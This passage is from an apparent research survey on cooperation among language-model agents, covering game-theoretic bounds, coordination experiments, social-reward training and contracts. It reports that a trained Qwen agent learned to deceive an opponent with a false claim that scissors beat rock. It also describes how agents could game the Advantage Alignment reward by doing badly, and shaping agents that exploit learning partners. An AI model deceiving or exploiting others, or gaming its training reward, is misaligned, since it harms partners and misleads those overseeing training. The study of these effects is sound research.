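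The bracketed term is the harm the switch does to others. Summing over all agents gives $C(s)$ on the left. If the sum on the right is never more than $a\,C(s^*) + b\,C(s)$, with $b$ below 1, then $C(s)/C(s^*)$ is at most $a/(1-b)$. For linear congestion games, $a = (5+4\gamma)/3$ and $b = (1-\gamma)/3$, which gives the formula in the table. The argument also applies to agents that learn by repeated play, as long as none could have done better on average with one fixed action.

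Rahn and Schäfer use the bracket to explain why altruism sometimes makes no difference. With a difference reward, the bracket is zero, so $\gamma$ drops out. Valid utility games are close enough to this case for the bound to stay at 2. Suppose one agent can review file 1 or file 2, and a second can review file 1 or do nothing. If the first reviews file 1 and the second does nothing, only one file is reviewed. Neither agent can raise that number by acting alone, although together they could review both files.

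Single-resource congestion games have no bad equilibria when every agent is fully altruistic and chooses a definite action, because whenever the load is badly spread, moving one agent lowers the total delay. Agents that randomize can still settle on a bad outcome. If five agents each pick one of five identical servers at random, the expected total delay is 9 instead of the 5 they would get with one agent per server, and this is an equilibrium at every $\gamma$.

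Each value of $\gamma$ has its own worst game, so these bounds do not predict that making a given group more altruistic will make it worse off. The theory also does not determine how often agents meet such a game or which of its equilibria they reach. The effect of altruism also depends on the size of the agents. When infinitely many users each add a negligible amount of traffic, the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises, according to earlier work cited in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013).

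Uneven altruism looks more dangerous. If some agents are fully altruistic and others selfish, Chen and colleagues' bound for linear congestion games rises to 7, though they do not show that any game reaches it. If agents can care about only some of the others, Rahn and Schäfer find a worst case of 17/3. For traffic with many small users, Brown (2020) proves in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that the worst-case harm from adding altruists to a class of road networks is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic and shrinks to zero as their share approaches 0 or 1.

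### A team reward with two equilibria

Malenfant's game of hidden hazards, introduced earlier, is a stag hunt when agents choose freely. Answering the easy question locally still pays 0.35, and a query costs 0.10. An agent that avoids its own hazard gets 0.15, and each gets a further 0.50 if all of them do. If an agent can avoid its hazard only after a warning, the payoffs for two agents are:

| | Agent 2 queries | Agent 2 answers locally |
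|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent 1 answers locally** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

For selfish agents, it is always an equilibrium for both to answer locally, because a single query cannot earn the team reward. It is also an equilibrium for both to query if a query costs at most 0.15. If the cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would be better off if both queried than if neither did, but each would gain by answering locally while the other queries.

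Agents that maximize the total payoff can also settle on not querying. If only one agent queries, its payoff falls by 0.45, including the local reward it gives up, and the warned agent's rises by only 0.15, so the total falls from 0.70 to 0.40. Not querying would stop being stable if a single warning were worth more than 0.45 to the agent that received it. As in the stag hunt, altruism lowers the confidence an agent needs to take the risk. A selfish agent should query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will, and a fully altruistic one only if it is at least 30% sure. In a group of ten selfish agents, each should query only if it expects each of the others to query with a probability of almost 99%.

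At a query cost of 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol queried every time and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time and succeeded in 78% of episodes, while Muse Spark 1.1 queried 51% of the time and succeeded in 22%. Fable 5 queried 27% of the time and never succeeded. Of the 14 open-weight models, 11 succeeded in at most 1.2% of episodes, compared with 12% for agents that picked valid actions at random.

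Most of these failures are plain errors that a better equilibrium would not fix, so they are not evidence of a bad one. Gemma-2-2B queried 78% of the time, but useful warnings got through in only 9% of cases, and several other models often gave answers in an invalid format.

Sol and Opus followed the rules well enough for their choices to be informative. Sol queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, which is twice the level at which a selfish agent would abandon a partner that queries. At a cost of 0.40, it queried 4% of the time. When Malenfant varied the team reward instead, Opus queried 89% of the time at a reward of 0.40, although a selfish agent would need at least 0.45. It queried 33% of the time at 0.30, where the two joint plans are equally good, and only 2% at 0.20.

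These models seem to have compared "we both query" with "we both answer locally", much like the *homo moralis* agent that asks what would happen if everyone did the same. Simple concern for the total fits the pattern less well, because at a cost of 0.40, two altruists that expected each other to query would keep querying for a total of 0.50, although both answering locally would give them 0.70. Beliefs could also explain the pattern, since a model may expect its partner to stop querying as the cost rises. Asking each model how likely its partner was to query would help distinguish these explanations.

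### When identical agents need to differ

Some groups end up in outcomes that are not even equilibria. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A, which had recently recovered from a failure, could finish six jobs, and server B could finish two. All nine agents saw the same record of a successful request to A. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 sent all nine requests to A every time, so six jobs finished and B went unused. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored the smaller server and finished only 4.88 jobs on average.

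Each agent was pursuing its own job, but selfishness did not cause the bad outcome. When everyone else chose A, an agent that switched to B would have finished its job for certain instead of with probability 6/9, and would have raised the group's total from six to seven. Adding a social weight would therefore help little. If all nine agents independently choose A with the same probability, they finish 7.29 jobs on average at the selfish equilibrium and 7.40 at the best possible probability, a difference of 0.11. Giving Sol's agents different random numbers, as described earlier, added 1.25 jobs, even though they were not told how to use the numbers.

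Sol sent almost as many requests to A when a group shared one number as when each agent had its own (160 and 158 of 216). But with a shared number, agents in the same group tended to choose alike, and 7 of 24 groups sent most of their requests to B. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing did not reliably spread out their requests either, because every agent received the same warning.

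Agents that share a goal can still miss the best outcome. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents a common loss of $(f - 1/3)^2$, where $f$ is the fraction that chose to participate. The best outcome is one participant, with a loss of 0.007. If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 0.056. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this expected loss when each agent had its own random identifier.

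When all four agents had the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, and the loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, worse than the 0.111 if nobody had ever participated. The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of the range, so agents with the same identifier made the same choice. In every unanimous group, any one agent could have lowered everyone's loss by choosing differently.

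Telling agents explicitly to choose at random and independently helped somewhat, but 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. Giving agents different identifiers also failed when the identifiers began with the same timestamp. These identifiers all looked like small numbers, so more than 90% of agents participated.

### Matching without a message

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. People who cannot communicate often settle on a *focal point*, an option that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when two people must name the same number. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) compares more than 20 models with human participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham on questions of this kind.

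When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Models from the same family gave the same answer more often than models in mixed groups. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised coordination in mixed groups to the human level or above.

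More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. The main comparison used Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better on the cultural questions.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that groups of four agents from different model families never coordinated in a stag hunt without messages, even though the payoffs made stag a focal point.

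### Messages, random numbers and assigned roles

Messages are most useful when agents have to match each other's actions. In the same experiment, one-word messages helped the mixed groups, but these groups still failed in nearly half of their attempts. In a second setting, with coalitions, messages raised cooperation from 52% to 100% and the average payoff from 17.9 to 30. Agents had the most success with the word "stag", which names the action, and less with "together" or "cooperate".

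A social weight can make such messages more believable. In Malenfant's game, a selfish agent that plans to answer locally gets 0.50 if its partner queries and 0.35 if it does not, so it gains by falsely promising to query. The partner would lose 0.45 by believing the promise. If the agent weights its partner's payoff more than 1/3 as much as its own, it has no incentive to mislead. Even an honest message fails if it arrives too late or nobody reads it, as often happened to the personal assistants in *Worse Together*.

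**Random numbers** suit the opposite problem, in which agents have to choose different options. The agents don't need messages or a leader, but because they choose independently, they still sometimes pick the same option. The table compares random numbers with shared inputs and with assigned roles, whose results are calculated.

| How the agents choose | Jobs finished, of 8 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | Loss in the participation task (GPT-6 Sol) |
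|---|---|---|
| Same number or identifier for all | 5.12 | 0.21 |
| Different number or identifier for each | 7.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Best independent choice, in theory | 7.40 | 0.053 |
| Assigned roles, in theory | 8 | 0.007 |

The measured losses in the second row are slightly below the theoretical best for independent choices, presumably by chance.

Random numbers do not work for every model. Haiku ignored them, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. A rule for using the number can help, but an incomplete rule can make results worse. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the rest choose freely, Haiku's completions rose from 6.00 to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the Luna agents who could choose freely also chose B. When the rule also told the rest to choose A, Haiku and Sol both reached 7.46. In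 a stag hunt, random choices would only make a mismatch more likely.

**Assigned roles** do best in theory because they remove the collisions, but someone has to know the capacities, know which agents are present and have the authority to assign the roles. Sending seven agents to A and two to B finishes all eight jobs that the servers can handle. This split is also an equilibrium for selfish agents, because moving from A to B lowers an agent's chance of success from 6/7 to 2/3, and moving from B to A lowers it from 1 to 3/4. The assignment therefore needs no contract or mediator to enforce it, whereas selfish agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma would ignore an assignment to cooperate.

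## What happens when models are trained on a social reward?

Two language models trained on the sum of their rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but a model trained only on its own reward can exploit them. Training methods that make cooperation depend on the partner's behavior are harder to exploit. So far, these results come only from small games with small models. The learned behavior carries over to new partners better than to new games.

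### Training each agent on its own reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma**: in each round, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, because the models have probably read about it.
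- **Split No-Comm**: the agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split**: the agents divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. The hands and requests become public before the next round.

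In both splitting games, if the agents request more coins in total than are available, they split the coins in proportion to their requests. Asking for all the coins is therefore the best choice in a single round of Trust-and-Split. If both agents always do this, each gets five coins per round, worth either 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5. If they told the truth and let the agent with the winning hand take all the coins, each would average 50.

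The training method, multi-agent GRPO, extends a standard reinforcement-learning technique that compares several attempts at the same task. Here each attempt is a whole game, and all games in a group share the same random events, such as the hands. A move's *advantage* is the agent's reward from that round onward, with later rounds discounted, minus the average for the other games in the group. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Each agent treats its partner as part of the environment.

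With this method, every model's payoff in every game ended up close to that of constant selfishness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them had started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins. The agents could have rewarded and punished each other over the ten rounds, but they did not learn to. Ending the game at a random time instead of after a fixed number of rounds made no difference.

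The same training can teach an agent to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted the claim. GPT-5 nano accepted the same false claim in a single run. Both opponents date from 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort, so a stronger model might notice the deception.

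### Training on the sum of rewards

The simplest social reward gives each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 per round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. Against a selfish agent, trained on its own reward, they averaged 17.5, while the selfish agent scored 50.6.

The cooperators' score is too low to be explained by generosity alone. An agent that asks for every coin when it has the winning hand, and for none when it does not, averages 25 against a partner that always asks for everything. The cooperators must also have given up coins worth 10 to them, perhaps because they had trained only with partners that did not take advantage of them.

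A smaller social weight would not prevent this exploitation. When an agent with the losing hand gives up its five coins, it loses 5 and its partner gains 50, so it will give way at any weight above 1/10 on the partner's payoff, whether or not the partner would do the same for it. In a single round, an agent therefore becomes exploitable at the same weight that makes cooperation worthwhile.

### Advantage Alignment

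To make cooperation conditional, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. Let $A_t$ be the agent's advantage in round $t$ and $B_t$ its partner's. Selfish training reinforces a move in proportion to $A_t$, and training on the sum of rewards uses $A_t + B_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A_t + h\,d\,B_t\sum_{k<t} d^{\,t-k}A_k$$

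where $d$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and $h$ sets the strength of the second term. The parts work as follows:

- $A_t$ is the agent's ordinary self-interest.
- $B_t$ measures whether the move turned out well for the partner.
- The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with recent rounds counting more.

The sum is positive if the earlier rounds went well and negative if they went badly, so training reinforces moves that help the partner in the first case and moves that hurt the partner in the second. The factor in front of $B_t$ is in effect a social weight that changes from round to round and can be negative. In Trust-and-Split, $h$ was 2 and $d$ was 0.96. If the only earlier round had an advantage of 0.3 (on the scale used in training), the weight on the partner is about 0.55, and an advantage of −0.3 gives about −0.55.

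When $h$ is large, an agent can exploit the formula by doing badly itself, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, which increases the second term. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest $h$ that reliably prevented selfish play in each game. Training requires the partner's rewards, which are easy to get here because the partner is a current or earlier copy of the same agent. The agent no longer needs them after training.

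The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named in each row.

| Agent trained with | Against own-reward agent | Against sum-of-rewards agent | Against Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Sum of rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Suppose two developers each choose a training method and want their own agent to earn as much as possible. If both train on the sum of rewards, either can gain slightly by switching to its own agent's reward, but the other's agent then loses almost two thirds of its income. If both use Advantage Alignment, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both train on their own agent's reward, so the choice between these two methods is a stag hunt. Advantage Alignment is the better choice of the two for a developer that sees more than a 10% chance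 that the other will also choose it, so the risk in choosing it is small.

The eight training runs averaged 41.6, but two of them ended in constant selfishness. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

The trained agents coped well with new partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate because cooperating gave it the highest reward. But the Advantage Alignment agents somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134 per round to such a partner's 103, compared with an average of 110 when they played each other. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

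It is not known whether the training carries over to new games, because each agent played only the game it had trained on. All the successful runs used Qwen 2.5 models in two-player games. Three runs used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with settings tuned for Qwen, and all three broke down after about 400 steps, with the model producing malformed output.

A special training rule may not be necessary. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learn to cooperate if they train with a wide enough variety of partners. They learn to adapt to a partner during play, which lets each put pressure on the other, and this mutual pressure leads to cooperation. However, when Piche and colleagues removed the second term of the formula and kept the earlier copies as partners, the agents became selfish in every run. The two results may be compatible, because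 copies of one agent are not very varied. Training the same Qwen models with a broader set of partners would test this.

### Shaping a partner that is still learning

Advantage Alignment is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent's training accounts for how its actions influence what its partner does or learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied a more direct form with two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One copy, the learner, updated after every 20-round game to increase its reward. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, using its total reward over all five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn to give up reward early if this changed the learner's behavior in its favor.

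In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and each got 1 per round. A shaper playing against an ordinary learner got 3.96 and held the learner to 0.10, although the learner could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. Results were similar whether the learner initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

Shaping can also solve coordination failures that a social weight does not fix. In a repeated stag hunt, two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs. With one shaper, the agents settled on stag in every run, and the average reward rose from 1.30 to 3.96 for both.

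When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a social reward, the sum of both agents' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. This reward included the partner's payoff even when the partner gained it by defecting against the shaper. With a reward that was highest for mutual cooperation, both agents cooperated in every run.

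This kind of shaping works only on a partner that updates its weights in response to the interaction. A deployed model with fixed weights is not exposed to it in the same way, but a model that later trains on records of its interactions might be.

### Why a shared reward is harder to learn from in larger groups

The noise that other agents add to a shared reward grows with the size of the group. In the public goods game from the first section with $c = 2$, if each of $n$ agents contributes either 0 or 10 at random, an agent that contributes raises the total reward by 10, whatever the group's size. The other agents' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{n-1}$. An agent needs about $4(n-1)$ games for the effect of contributing to be twice the statistical error in measuring it. That is 4 games for a pair, 16 for a group of five and 396 for a group of a hundred.

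GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from the reward for each game, which removes only the influences that are the same in every game. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) set out to penalize agents for being easy to exploit, but a penalty that is identical for every game in the group cancels, so the agent learns nothing from it. The other agents' choices differ from game to game, so their effect on the reward remains as noise. Replaying the same choices in every game would remove this noise, but that is difficult when the other agents react to what the agent does. A difference reward, described earlier, removes the same noise by subtraction.

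Noise can stop learning even with two agents. When Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment without comparing games that had the same hands, the average reward in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27, close to the untrained model's. The language-model training experiments in this section have at most three agents, so they do not show how serious the problem is in large groups, though the seven small neural networks that Willis and colleagues trained with shared rewards did learn to cooperate.

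### Paying each agent for its own contribution

One way to give each agent a clearer signal is to add a reward for its own work. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, do this in MAC-SPGG, a public goods game in which language models take turns working on one task. Each model sees either the previous model's answer or all earlier answers, and the last model's answer is the group's. Agent $i$ receives

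$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{r}{n}C - P\,[C<B] + g\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

Here $\ell_i$ is how much work the agent does, for example in tokens, $c_i$ is the quality score of its own answer, and $C$ is the score of the final answer. Every agent receives the penalty $P$ if $C$ is below the threshold $B$. The last term, which is new, gives an agent more reward when both its own answer and the final answer are good.

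Let $\ell'$ be the highest cost of one more point of quality for any agent, measured at the maximum score. Liang and colleagues prove that there is a unique equilibrium in which the task succeeds if

$$r > n\ell', \qquad g > \frac{B(\ell' B - r/n)}{c_{min}}, \qquad P > \left(\ell' + \frac{g\,c_{max}}{B} + \frac{r}{n}\right)(c_{max}-c_{min})$$

where $c_{min}$ and $c_{max}$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that each agent's plan remains the best one after any earlier moves.

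Under the theorem, every agent also contributes a positive amount, but this follows from the assumption that a model always produces an answer with a score above zero. Much of the rest of the result follows from the first condition, which requires that an agent gain more from its share of one more point in the final score than it loses by producing that point. In the ordinary public goods game, this corresponds to a pot that grows by a factor larger than $n$, so even a selfish agent wants to contribute. The last agent's score is the final score, so under this condition it faces no dilemma. The new term matters more for earlier agents, whose work affects the final score only through what later agents do with it. A developer can choose such generous rewards during training, but agents that work for different users may not face them afterwards.

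Liang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that chooses each model's generation settings. Their main group is SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Group | What each model sees | GSM8K without mechanism | GSM8K with | MMLU without | MMLU with |
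|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous answer | 79 | 93 | 72 | 78 |
| Three different models | All earlier answers | 77 | 96 | 71 | 72 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | Previous answer | 77 | 94 | 71 | 78 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | All earlier answers | 74 | 95 | 68 | 80 |

On the math problems, most of the gain recovers accuracy lost by chaining the models together. A single Qwen3-8B got 92% right when its prompt included worked examples, better than three copies without the mechanism. The comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off, so it cannot separate the effect of the incentive terms from that of training in general. Training the same policy on the final score alone would help separate them. The experiments include no selfish partners, and the results depend on which model goes last. With SmolLM2 last, GSM8K accuracy was between 61% and 72%, even with the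 mechanism.

### Rewarding a model and its user together

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a social reward to one model and its user. Before answering, the model writes a payoff table for itself and the user, covering options such as answering directly or asking a clarifying question. It then picks the option with the highest joint welfare. The training reward is $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ is the model's, so the reward is zero if either's welfare is zero.

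User welfare and model welfare are calculated scores, not measurements of how anyone fares. User welfare combines answer quality with penalties for length and delay. Model welfare also includes quality and length, but 40% of it depends on whether the model follows the required reasoning format and writes a good payoff table.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 7.2% higher on joint welfare, averaged over four datasets, than models trained on the best alternative reward for each dataset. This is unsurprising because joint welfare was its training reward. In three of the four datasets, a model trained on user welfare alone left the user better off. For questions about harmful requests, user welfare was 0.75 after training on user welfare alone and 0.62 after training on joint welfare.

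On three datasets that the model had not trained on, answer quality was on average 7.4% higher than with the best alternative. Nearly all of this gain came from one dataset of harmful requests, where quality was 23% higher. It was 1% higher on math problems and 2% lower on ambiguous questions. Zhu and colleagues also trained a larger Qwen model directly on classic games, including bargaining and a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. Its rewards did not settle, and the training did not systematically affect its math performance. The researchers leave groups of agents to future work.

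### Fine-tuning on examples of good choices

A developer can also train a model without rewards by having it imitate choices computed from a chosen payoff. Lu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o this way using the *homo moralis* payoff described earlier, in which an agent considers what would happen if its partner acted as it does. They trained a second version on examples of purely selfish choices. They used only the Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma to train both versions, so testing them on other games can show whether they learned a general preference.

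Results from the Ultimatum Game suggest that the fine-tuned models did not learn to maximize their assigned payoffs. In the most unequal version of the game, the responder gets 15 by accepting and 10 by rejecting. Neither the selfish nor the *homo moralis* payoff gives any reason to reject, yet the selfish model never accepted and the *homo moralis* model accepted 2% of the time. GPT-4o without fine-tuning accepted 54% of the time. In the Trust Game, where one player can return part of an investment or keep everything, the selfish model returned money 55% of the time, although keeping it paid more.

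Lu and colleagues also had pairs of models set prices as competing sellers for 300 rounds. In a single round, the equilibrium price for selfish sellers is 1.47, and the price that maximizes their joint profit is 1.93. A *homo moralis* seller gives some weight to what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, which favors high prices. With the weight used in the fine-tuning, the equilibrium price works out to about 1.71. When the prompt encouraged competition, the *homo moralis* models charged slightly less than 1.47 in many rounds. When it encouraged long-run profit, they charged more than 1.47 but less than the other models. This was good for buyers, but it is not what the payoff implies. Fine-tuning changed the models' behavior in this new setting but did not give them the intended preference there.

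Imitating good play can also make a model easier to exploit. Arumugam and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples from expert strategies and measured how much hostile opponents earned beyond what they would under fair play. For Gemma 4 in a negotiation over several items, this excess rose from 0.06 to 6.03 because the model had learned to concede too readily. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on such losses brought it down to 0.14. In a simple form of poker, however, the examples reduced Gemma's losses to zero. The tests used the same hostile strategies as the penalty calculation, so a low score does not guarantee that the model can resist new ones.

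## Can contracts and other rules do what social weights cannot?

Contracts and other rules can get selfish agents to cooperate, so they do not depend on every deployer installing a social weight. When researchers told six language models to maximize their own points, contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, while reputation recovered only about a quarter. But rules require someone who can see what the agents do and, often, enforce the consequences.

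### Who chooses the weight?

In most of the calculations so far, one designer sets every agent's payoff. But several deployers may each configure an agent, and each cares about its own result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) describes this as two games with the same actions. The agents' game uses the payoffs that the agents maximize, including any social weight. The principals' game uses the payoffs that the deployers receive, which do not include the social weight.

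Suppose two deployers each pick an agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. A selfish agent always defects. A fully social agent, which maximizes the sum of private payoffs, always cooperates, because that always raises the sum. The deployers therefore receive:

| | Deployer 2 picks a social agent | Deployer 2 picks a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer 1 picks a social agent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
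| **Deployer 1 picks a selfish agent** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The deployers face the original Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish agent earns its deployer 1 more whatever the other deployer does, so both pick selfish agents and get 1 each. Partial weights don't help, since an agent with $\gamma$ below 1/2 defects and one with $\gamma$ above 1/2 cooperates. The agents trained on summed rewards lost heavily to selfish ones, which corresponds to the top right cell.

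The dilemma disappears if one organization deploys both agents and collects both payoffs. A social weight is therefore easier to justify for a company's own team of agents than for agents that unrelated parties send to a shared platform.

### When does concern for others survive?

A deployer could still gain from a social agent if others saw the agent's preferences and responded to them. Economists studied this with human delegates. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when everyone knows the contracts players have signed with their delegates, any Pareto-optimal outcome (one where no player can gain without another losing) can become the unique equilibrium. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) argues that secret contracts generally cannot serve as commitments under standard assumptions, but can when those assumptions fail.

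In the Prisoner's Dilemma, visibility alone is not enough, because a selfish partner defects even when it can see that the other agent is social. An agent does better if it cooperates only when it can see that its partner will too. Two such conditional agents earn 2 each, and one that meets a selfish agent defects and earns 1. If deployers can choose only between selfish and conditional agents, a deployer never does worse by choosing the conditional one.

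In related work, researchers study which preferences spread when higher-earning types multiply, much as deployers might copy the most profitable agents. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that this depends on how the agents' choices interact. Choices are *strategic complements* if more effort by one agent makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes effort less worthwhile.

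*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example in which efforts are substitutes. Two agents fish in one lake, and an agent that puts in effort $x$ while the other puts in $y$ gets $(10 - y/2)x - x^2$. Two selfish agents choose 4 each and get 16 each. If a selfish agent instead meets a spiteful one, which puts a weight of −1/2 on its partner's payoff, the spiteful agent chooses 4.52, and the selfish agent sees that its partner is spiteful and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful agent gets 16.02 and the selfish one 14.98, so spite spreads, even though two spiteful agents get only 14.81 each.

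More generally, if the payoff is $(m + ky)x - x^2$, the stable weight on the partner's payoff is

$$\gamma = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

For the lake, $k = -1/2$ and the stable weight is −0.2, which leaves each agent with 15.6. With $k = 1/2$, as in teamwork, the stable weight is +1/3, and each agent gets 46.9 instead of the 44.4 that two selfish agents would get. When agents share a budget or a congested server, their demands are often substitutes, as in the lake, so making their preferences visible could reward deployers for using spiteful agents.

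These results assume that agents always adapt to their partner's preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds agents that commit to a fixed action and so cannot be pressured into giving way. Altruism and spite are then no longer uniquely stable. They become stable again if agents play many different games and each game-specific rule reduces their payoff by enough. That condition might apply to general-purpose language models, but it can favor spite as well as altruism.

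Selfishness prevails if agents meet at random and cannot observe each other's preferences, but it can lose if agents tend to meet their own kind. Let $r$ be the probability that a rare type meets another of its type. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rare defector among cooperators earns $3(1-r) + r = 3 - 2r$ on average, while the cooperators earn almost 2, so defectors cannot spread if $r$ is above 1/2. According to Alger, the stable preference is generally *homo moralis* with $\kappa = r$. Copies of one model that deal mainly with each other would have a high $r$, while agents in an open marketplace might not.

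Agents may also be able to choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that types that cooperate efficiently with their own kind can then prevail even if nobody can observe preferences. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models the evolution of both preferences and the ability to fake them, and finds that stable populations generally reach only efficient outcomes. The work on complexity costs raises the objection that a type must imitate an inefficient population while secretly cooperating with its own kind in order to displace it, and the complexity of doing so may outweigh the benefit.

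### Four ways to change the rules

The alternative is to leave the agents selfish and change the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four *cooperation mechanisms*, none of which forbids defection or adds payoff from outside the group.

With **repetition**, the same agents remember earlier rounds, and after each round they play again with some probability. Suppose each cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. If the probability of another round is 0.8, they play five rounds on average, so cooperating earns each agent an average of 10. Defecting from the start earns 3 in the first round and an average of 4 from the rest, for a total of 7. In this game, cooperation is stable if the probability is at least 1/2. The agents must not know which round is the last, because they would defect in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to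 the start.

With **reputation**, agents change partners every round but see each new partner's record. A record of defection may mean that the partner exploited someone or punished an exploiter. To tell these apart, an agent also needs the records of its partner's earlier partners.

With **mediation**, agents can let a third party act for them according to a plan everyone knows in advance. The mediator cooperates for everyone if all agents delegate, and otherwise defects for those that delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent never earns less by delegating than by acting for itself.

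With a **contract**, agents agree beforehand on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose each agent that cooperates collects 1.5 from the other:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The payments cancel if both agents cooperate, but a lone defector gives the other agent half of its 3 points. Each agent now earns 0.5 points more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point from a lone defector makes cooperation dominant.

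These are also the payoffs of two agents with a social weight of λ = 1, which pool their payoffs and split them equally. A payment of $M$ up to 1.5 corresponds to $\lambda = M/1.5$, so the minimum payment of 1 matches the threshold of λ = 2/3 calculated earlier. The contract and the weight create the same incentives, but a selfish deployer has a reason to accept the contract and not the weight. Refusing the contract leaves both sides with 1, whereas a deployer that keeps its agent selfish when the other agent is social earns 3.

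In larger groups, the contract should take effect only if everyone signs. In CoopEval's public goods game, three agents get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if none do. If two sign and contribute without the third, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. The third agent therefore does better by staying out, unless staying out cancels the contract.

### Universal defection is still an equilibrium

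Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish agents. For any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough probability of another round, and reputation requires the fuller records.

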